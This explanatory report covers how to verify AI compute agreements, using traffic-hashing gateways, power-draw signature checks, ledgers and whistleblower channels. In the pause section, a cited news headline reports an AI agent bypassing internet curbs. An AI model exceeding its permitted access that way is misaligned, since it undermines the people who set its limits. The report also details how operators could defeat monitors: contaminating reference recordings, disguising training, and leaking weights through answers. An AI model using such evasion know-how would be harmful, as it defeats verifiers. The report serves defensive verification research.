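*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors, proposes a record that doesn't depend on the scheduler. A "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on every connection between the cluster and the outside world and hash all traffic in both directions. The operator would then have to show that its declared work explains that traffic. Someone who bypassed the scheduler would still have to send any results through the gateway.

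The process has four steps:

1. **Clean.** Data travels in packets, each with a header that contains technical details such as port numbers. The device replaces details that a sender could use to hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. Some replacements have to be random. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them, so neither side controls the outcome.
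2. **Hash.** The device hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter copies this signal to the operator, who can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. **Store.** The operator keeps the contents, along with a record of which requests and answers belong to each hash.
4. **Challenge.** The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and replays the work.

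Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the cluster sends two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To explain that hash, the operator has to provide both requests, and the facility has to reproduce all 150 packets exactly. More packets per hash would mean fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each check.

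The verifier can use this record in the chip-hour ledger. If each of the 10,000 chips can generate 2,000 tokens per second, the cluster can generate 20 million tokens per second. If the explained traffic averages 12 million tokens per second, 40% of the capacity is still unexplained. The real capacity depends on the model and the length of the requests, so the verifier would have to measure it by replay.

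Storage looks affordable. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips, serving at full speed all year and sending every token in its own 200-byte message, would produce about 1,260 petabytes of data. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Most operators would need much less space, because they could send several tokens together, compress the data or regenerate messages from the tokens.

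The paper specifies the device's position, its main parts, which side relies on each part and how the parts check one another. The device has been simulated in software but has not yet been tested in hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other groups have already built many of the components for different purposes. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. By the paper's estimate, a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

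### Hidden work that stays inside

The gateway limits what an operator can export from a cluster but doesn't directly prevent hidden work on it. An operator could secretly train a model and leave it there, or try to send it out slowly inside ordinary answers.

Slow export is possible because a replay that allows small numerical differences also allows small changes to the answers, which can carry information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full load could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a terabyte in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000-chip cluster could export a 140 GB model in six and a half days. These are worst cases, in which the operator controls every answer. Exactly repeatable inference could remove most of the leak.

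Even a tiny leak may matter, because a valuable result such as a plan or chemical formula that a hidden model worked out might fit in a kilobyte, while model weights take up many gigabytes. The paper therefore recommends combining the gateway with checks on how much computing the chips do. The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming into the cluster. It works only if no other connection exists, so someone has to guard the building against concealed cables and radio transmitters.

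A training cluster poses a further difficulty because it sends out very little data. The engineer's run would bring in about two terabytes of text and export a 140 GB model. In between, her 512 chips could work for 11 days without sending any results through the gateway. The hashes could identify the data that went in and the model that came out, but would give little evidence of what the chips did during that time.

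### Traffic between the chips

Training is easier to observe inside the cluster, where chips exchange gradients at every step. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between machines or chips. The verifier would compare the sample with the data the declared work should have produced.

Nobody has yet worked out how to establish from this traffic, including the programs sent to the chips, that the cluster ran the declared work and nothing else. A sample that matches the declaration is evidence that the declared work ran. To show that nothing else ran, the verifier also has to rule out other work between the samples and work that sent no data past a tap because it stayed within one machine.

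Cankaya gives practical reasons to start by recording traffic at the edge of the cluster rather than between chips. Traffic between chips is much heavier, so it is more expensive to record, and a device that holds up packets to clean them would slow the computation. This traffic consists mostly of large blocks of numbers, which are hard to interpret without the operator's account of which step produced them. Passive optical splitters would avoid the delay, but engineers are still investigating whether they work reliably at these speeds.

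Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. The operator would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Suppose each group has an outside connection of one gigabit per second. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 200 bytes per token, a group would need about 0.4 gigabits per second for serving. But if the groups tried to train a 70-billion-weight model together, each would send around 140 GB of gradients at every step. That would take 19 minutes, compared with ten seconds for a whole step in the engineer's run.

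The limit would support a claim that a cluster only serves models, and the verifier wouldn't have to read any code. It would still allow training within a group. At the rate used above, 128 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, which is below the EU's threshold but enough for a lot of fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better distributed training methods could reduce the traffic that training needs, so the parties would have to review the limit regularly.

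### Verifying a claimed pause

A company that says it has paused training is claiming that work did not happen, which is the hardest thing to prove with a job log. OpenAI announced two such pauses in 2026. On 18 August, it said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), this pause covered other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)".

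The first announcement covered one kind of training and the second covered certain models, so neither claimed that all training had stopped. A verifier would need a list of the models and activities included in each pause, including whether generating rollouts counts. If a company stops updating a model but keeps generating rollouts, it can train on them as soon as the pause ends. The September wording would cover many rollouts, since AI agents normally use tools.

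An operator might make the stronger claim that its clusters were doing no training. Several records could support this claim, but none would be enough alone.

| Record | What it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from every scheduler | No declared training job ran | Work outside the schedulers |
| Dated hashes of the weights on every serving machine | The models in service didn't change | Models that were not in service |
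| Hash of the last checkpoint before the pause, with a replay of the first step after it | The declared run resumed where it had stopped | Training on a copy of the model |
| Chip-hour ledger | Too little unexplained capacity for a large run | Smaller runs |
| Memory checks on idle machines | Those machines had no room for a model | Machines that were serving |
| Gateway hashes | Declared work explains the traffic | Hidden work whose results stayed inside |

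The ledger and the memory checks are the most useful, because they cover work that nobody declared. During a pause, an operator will probably move some of the chips to serving or research rather than leave them idle. If it moves 3,000 chips to serving, the token count in the gateway's record should rise accordingly. If the count doesn't rise, the operator has to explain what those chips are doing.

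A two-week pause on 10,000 chips covers 3.36 million chip-hours. If 9% of them were unexplained, the operator could perform 4.4 × 10²³ operations in those hours, more than twice as many as the engineer's entire run used. An unexplained share of 1% would still leave 33,600 chip-hours, enough to run her 512 chips for almost three days. A good ledger could therefore support the claim that no large training run took place, but it could not rule out smaller ones. To do that, the operator would have to switch off the idle chips or fill their memory, and restrict the rest to approved serving programs that can't change weights.

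Most of this evidence has to exist before the pause begins. A verifier who arrives two weeks later can read the logs but can't go back to test an idle machine's memory or get a hash from the first day. An operator that expects to make such a claim should already be committing to its records daily.

### Asking the people who run the cluster

Staff may know about work that is missing from the records. An administrator knows which systems can start programs on the machines, a technician may have noticed that a supposedly idle row was hot, and an engineer remembers roughly how long her training run took. Baker and colleagues point out that employees can expose a false declaration without knowing that anyone has broken the rules.

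For this to work, employees need to see what the operator declared. Baker and colleagues suggest loading the declaration onto a computer that the operator's representative supervises. Each employee would read only the parts about their own work and say whether those parts were correct. The verifier would hash the file to confirm that it matched the declaration already received, so the operator couldn't show its staff a more honest version than it gave the verifier.

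Employees also need a safe way to talk. An encrypted message offers little protection if the employer controls the computer or has a camera in the room. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular visits to a nearby office that the verifier secures. All relevant employees would attend for the same length of time, whether or not they had anything to report, so a long visit wouldn't identify a whistleblower. The verifier could use publications and social media to check that the operator hadn't left anyone important off the list of attendees.

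Rewards may encourage employees to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their information leads to, and it awarded about $600 million in 2023. An AI agreement might also have to offer asylum, since an employee who reports a violation by their own government could be in danger at home.

It is hard to say how often anyone would come forward. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a hidden run has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 50 people but only 23% with five. An operator would also choose the most loyal people it could find. A hidden run that used 900 of a cluster's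 10,000 chips might need only a small team, but that team would have to keep the electricians, technicians and other administrators from noticing.

The verifier should ask specific questions about missing records, such as whether anyone can start a program without the main scheduler, which machines left the shared pool last month and who approved their removal. If an administrator mentions a second scheduler that the declaration left out, the verifier can demand its log, check the jobs in it and recalculate the ledger. If the operator says the log no longer exists, the chip-hours it would have covered stay in the ledger's unexplained column.

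## Checking declarations against electrical measurements

A program that someone starts outside the scheduler still draws current, and a verifier can measure that current without using the operator's software. It is harder to tell from the measurement whether the chip did the declared work. Scher and Thiergart doubted that general patterns of power use would be enough, because a state could easily tolerate slowing its training by 20% or so to make it look like inference. They suggested a narrower test. During temporary access to the code, an inspector confirms that the chips are running an approved model and records their power draw. After that, the inspector checks only that the power draw stays close to the recording.

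Kimpson calls this a signature check. In November 2026 he published an experiment on one, having found no earlier test that used external sensors.

The more common approach is a classifier, a program that learns to recognise training from labelled examples of training and other work. The verifier collects the examples on its own chips, including any disguises it can think of, and then applies the classifier to the operator's chips. The classifier may be inaccurate on a different chip or a disguise the verifier didn't anticipate. A signature check uses only examples of declared work, so an operator would have to make hidden training look like that work, which is harder than making it look unlike training. But the verifier needs a good recording of everything the operator declares.

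### One chip and 23.4 hours of current

Kimpson used a single NVIDIA H200 chip and a small language model with 168 million weights. He clamped a probe around the chip's supply cable to measure changes in the current about 200,000 times a second. He recorded 23.4 hours of measurements while the chip generated text, read prompts, sat idle, and trained the model both openly and in several disguised forms, some of them alongside inference.

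The check works as follows:

1. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, which capture the rhythm and shape of the current but not its overall level.
2. A model called an isolation forest learns from windows of declared work. It builds 500 random trees, each of which repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers and a cut-off, and splits the windows into two groups.
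3. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits. If a window takes *h* splits on average and a typical one takes *c*, its score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), so a typical window scores 0.5 and a stranger one scores higher.
4. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold at a score that 5% of their windows exceed. In the main test this was 0.629.
5. A new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

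The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including every disguised form in the experiment. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began. For the rest, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. There were no alarms in those 28 minutes, though a test that short cannot statistically rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour while the chip is busy. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many on a large cluster, since 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 an hour. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for groups of chips that raise them at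 the same time, as the chips in a large training run should.

The margin was also small. The best-hidden training scored as low as 0.658, not far above the threshold, and a few windows of honest serving scored higher than that.

### Gaps and contamination in the reference

The reference consists of the recordings used to train the model and those used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when part of the reference is missing.

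| Work used to teach the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the inspectors forgot to record an idle chip. The monitor therefore flags idleness as undeclared work and is almost always in alarm, so the inspectors would soon notice the mistake. An operator that forgets to declare a workload would usually cause the same kind of failure.

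The third row is more dangerous. The model's training data included no idle chips, so it gives them very high scores, and half of the windows used to set the threshold are idle. The rule raises the threshold to 0.786 to keep 95% of those windows below it. All the hidden training then scores below the threshold too. The monitor raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working.

An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training while the inspectors record. Even a little training in the recordings used to set the threshold raises it, and training in the other recordings makes the model classify training as normal. In one test, a minute and a half of training in 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid one form of training. Neither kind of contamination causes alarms on declared work.

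A verifier can test for silent failures by running known training on the monitored chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. In the third row of the table, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, so one test would have exposed the problem. But after the minute and a half of contamination, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed hidden training. Passing the test therefore shows only that the monitor can detect training similar to the sample. The sample should include training mixed with the operator's declared serving, because this mixture is harder to distinguish from serving alone.

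### Recording the reference

The inspectors therefore have to control the recording session rather than accept a file from the operator. They should choose the time, supply some of the requests, and confirm which programs are running. Replaying a sample of the requests afterwards would help, but they would also need attested software or a restricted serving program to rule out a second program running beside the declared one.

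A single session is too short to build a reference from. When Kimpson built a small reference from about four minutes of decode, the monitor flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. References that covered several days were much more stable. Inspectors should also keep some recordings of every declared workload out of the reference and check that the monitor accepts them. A new model or serving program may need a new recording, so an operator that updates its software every week could create frequent work for inspectors.

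The agreement also has to allow the tests with known training, which would otherwise break the rule the inspectors enforce. The training could use a small public model, and the operator could delete the result under supervision.

An alarm shows only that the work was unlike the declaration. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it also flagged a training program that discarded every update. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Software records would help in that investigation, because the verifier could ask for the job log and profiler trace from the minute of the alarm, provided the operator had already committed to them.

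### Classifiers, and who takes the reading

Two earlier studies from 2026 trained classifiers on examples of AI training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp measured current with a probe much like Kimpson's. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA's monitoring software reports once a second, including power, temperature and memory use.

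| | Kimpson | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | External probe | External probe | Software on the machine |
| Chips | One H200 | One H200 | Nine models of chip |
| AI models | One, with 168 million weights | 17, with 4 to 21 billion weights | Many, including training at 70 billion weights |
| Learns from | Declared work | Labelled examples | Labelled examples |
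| Main result | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
| Hardest disguises, if new to the classifier | Not applicable | 48–88% detected | 43–87% detected |

The main results are not directly comparable because accuracy also counts mistakes on permitted work and each study used different workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97% is for AI models that their classifier had not seen. They raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule based on the brief dip in current during an optimizer update. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

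Rahman and Tajdari provide the best evidence that a method can work on different hardware. When they tested their classifier on a chip model left out of its training examples, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work. But it falsely flagged about 3% of non-training windows as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips that were only serving would produce about 300 false detections at any moment.

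Kimpson's data show how classifiers can fail on unfamiliar serving work. He followed Gargiulo and Kulp's method to train two classifiers on their published recordings. The one trained with their disguised examples labelled all of his declared prefill as training. The other accepted nearly all the prefill but missed one of his hidden training runs. His equipment settings differed from theirs, so the test was not perfectly fair. A verifier should still test any classifier on the operator's declared work before relying on it.

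The source of the readings matters more than a percentage point of accuracy. An operator can forge software readings or replay old ones, so a verifier that distrusts the operator needs its own probe or meter, protected by seals and inspections.

Software readings and external power measurements can also support each other. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that the software reported with readings from an external smart plug, matching the times to within half a second. A treaty verifier could make the same comparison with a sealed meter. An operator that replayed old software readings would then need ones that matched the real power use from second to second. The meter could not be used to check the software's other eight readings, such as memory use.

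Like a profiler trace, a probe's recording can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered models' weights from physical signals. Their own probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer. An agreement could therefore limit the sampling rate and keep the raw recording on a machine that both sides trust, which would release only the alarms.

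### Matching a job log to a power record

A verifier with a power meter can test individual entries in a job log even without a signature for each workload. Operators and researchers already combine job logs with power readings. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (2024) matched Slurm jobs to measurements that each machine recorded every 30 seconds. For example, one job ran on machine r10n2 from 07:54:55 to 18:07:00, so the roughly 1,200 readings from that machine in that period belonged to that job.

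| Entry in the log | What the power record should show | Innocent reasons for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Job start and end | A rise and fall on the named machines | Clock errors, or a slow start while data loads |
| Number of chips | A rise of about the right size | Power limits, or chips that wait for work |
| Checkpoint saves | A brief drop at each save | Saving in the background, or power smoothing |
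| Idle machine | Low, steady power | Hardware tests |

If each of the engineer's 64 machines draws 3 kilowatts when idle and 10 when training, power should rise by about 450 kilowatts when her job starts. If it rises by 900, either the job used twice the logged number of machines or something else started at the same time. If it rises 40 minutes before the logged start, the operator has to explain what the machines were doing.

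The verifier also has to look for power use that matches no job, so it needs readings from every machine, including idle ones. The machine-level data in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), for example, cover the entire cluster and don't depend on the scheduler. If the verifier assumes that a machine with no readings is switched off, an operator could hide a machine by disabling its sensors. *Predicting System-level Power for a Hybrid Supercomputer* (2016) made this assumption about machines with no component readings, which is reasonable in a study of an honest centre.

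Power readings from different places also disagree for ordinary reasons. On the Sierra supercomputer, wall meters covered groups of 360 machines, while software recorded the energy each job used. To reconcile the two, *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) allowed 15 watts per machine for network switches and 15% for losses in power supplies and elsewhere. On the engineer's 640 kilowatts, 15% is 96 kilowatts. If the true loss were only 10%, the extra 32 kilowatts would be enough to power three undeclared machines, or 24 chips. The verifier should measure the losses itself with a known load instead of accepting the operator's figure.

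### Checkpoints and the rhythm of training

Saving a checkpoint often interrupts computation on every chip at once. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) recorded the current while a small language model trained, which fell from its peak almost to the idle level at each save. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (Ma, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from Hu and colleagues showing that power on a cluster of 2,336 NVIDIA A100 chips fell from about 0.45 megawatts to below 0.3.

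The engineer's program saves a checkpoint every 2.8 hours. Over 11 days, the verifier could compare about 95 save times in the storage log with the drops in the power record. Drops at all of the declared times would strongly support the log, though a single drop means little because a fault or restart can also cause one. Similar regular drops on a cluster that supposedly only serves models would justify a closer look.

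The absence of drops is much weaker evidence, because some programs save in the background while training continues. Operators also have good reasons to smooth their power use, since sudden changes can destabilise the electricity supply. Ma and colleagues propose filling the drops with inference jobs that can wait, which reduced disturbances in simulations of a small independent power system. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the pulses caused by training on a region-scale cluster.

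These pulses come from individual training steps. Every few seconds, when the chips finish computing and exchange gradients, a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this rhythm with a meter for the whole building, even if the time between steps drifts. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In simulations where no one tried to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of windows.

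The most effective disguise made the amount of work per step very uneven. Over a simulated day, 13% of runs that used it escaped detection. In a small experiment with real training, it required 93% more computing to reach the same result. That much extra computing would deter many operators, though perhaps not a state with spare chips.

The method searches for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, so it would miss the engineer's ten-second steps unless the verifier extended the range and used longer recordings. Servers that only read prompts, or that process large batches of stored requests, might also produce a regular rhythm without training anything.

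Smoothing a cluster's power draw can also hide what its chips are doing. If a battery does the smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself. Moving the meter doesn't help when the smoothing software runs on the chips. An agreement could require operators to declare such software and to switch it off at times on a group of machines too small to disturb the grid.

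### Why total energy is a weak check

A verifier might hope to skip the patterns and simply compare total energy with the declared work, for example to check the chip-hour ledger. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If the declared work is *C* operations and each could plausibly cost between *r*(low) and *r*(high) joules, the energy left over for hidden work allows at most

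*H* = (*r*(high) − *r*(low)) × *C* / *r*(hidden)

operations, where *r*(hidden) is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. This leaves out uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, which adds to the total. If an operation costs 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy, an operator that declares 100 operations could hide up to 50 more, provided the chips have time to run them.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work power readings could miss. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. The limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced several other restrictions. On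 a 10,000-chip cluster, that is still equivalent to 590 chips at full speed, so power totals can support an account of the cluster's work but can't replace one.

### From one chip to a cluster

Nobody has yet tested a signature check on the kind of cluster an agreement would cover. Kimpson's probe measured one chip running one small model. When a large model runs on many chips, their coordination might make its signature clearer, or other work on the same power supply might obscure it. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6% of disguised training across several chips, but they used software readings. The building-level results come entirely from simulated power data.

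Mixed workloads may be the hardest practical problem. A commercial service might run dozens of models, with traffic that changes by the hour, and the reference would have to cover them all. Kimpson didn't test how much more recording a longer declaration would need. The more kinds of work the reference covers, the easier it may be for hidden training to resemble one of them. An agreement might also permit small amounts of fine-tuning, and then detecting an optimizer update would not be enough to show a violation.

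The operators in these experiments were also less resourceful than a state would be. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to his monitor. Rahman and Tajdari let the evading side study their classifier, and some of its new disguises then evaded detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining the classifier on those disguises restored detection, but a real verifier might never get a labelled example of the disguise it faced.

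A useful next experiment would be to put the verifier's meters on a full rack under changing customer traffic, and reward a separate team with full knowledge of the detector for hiding training from it. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.
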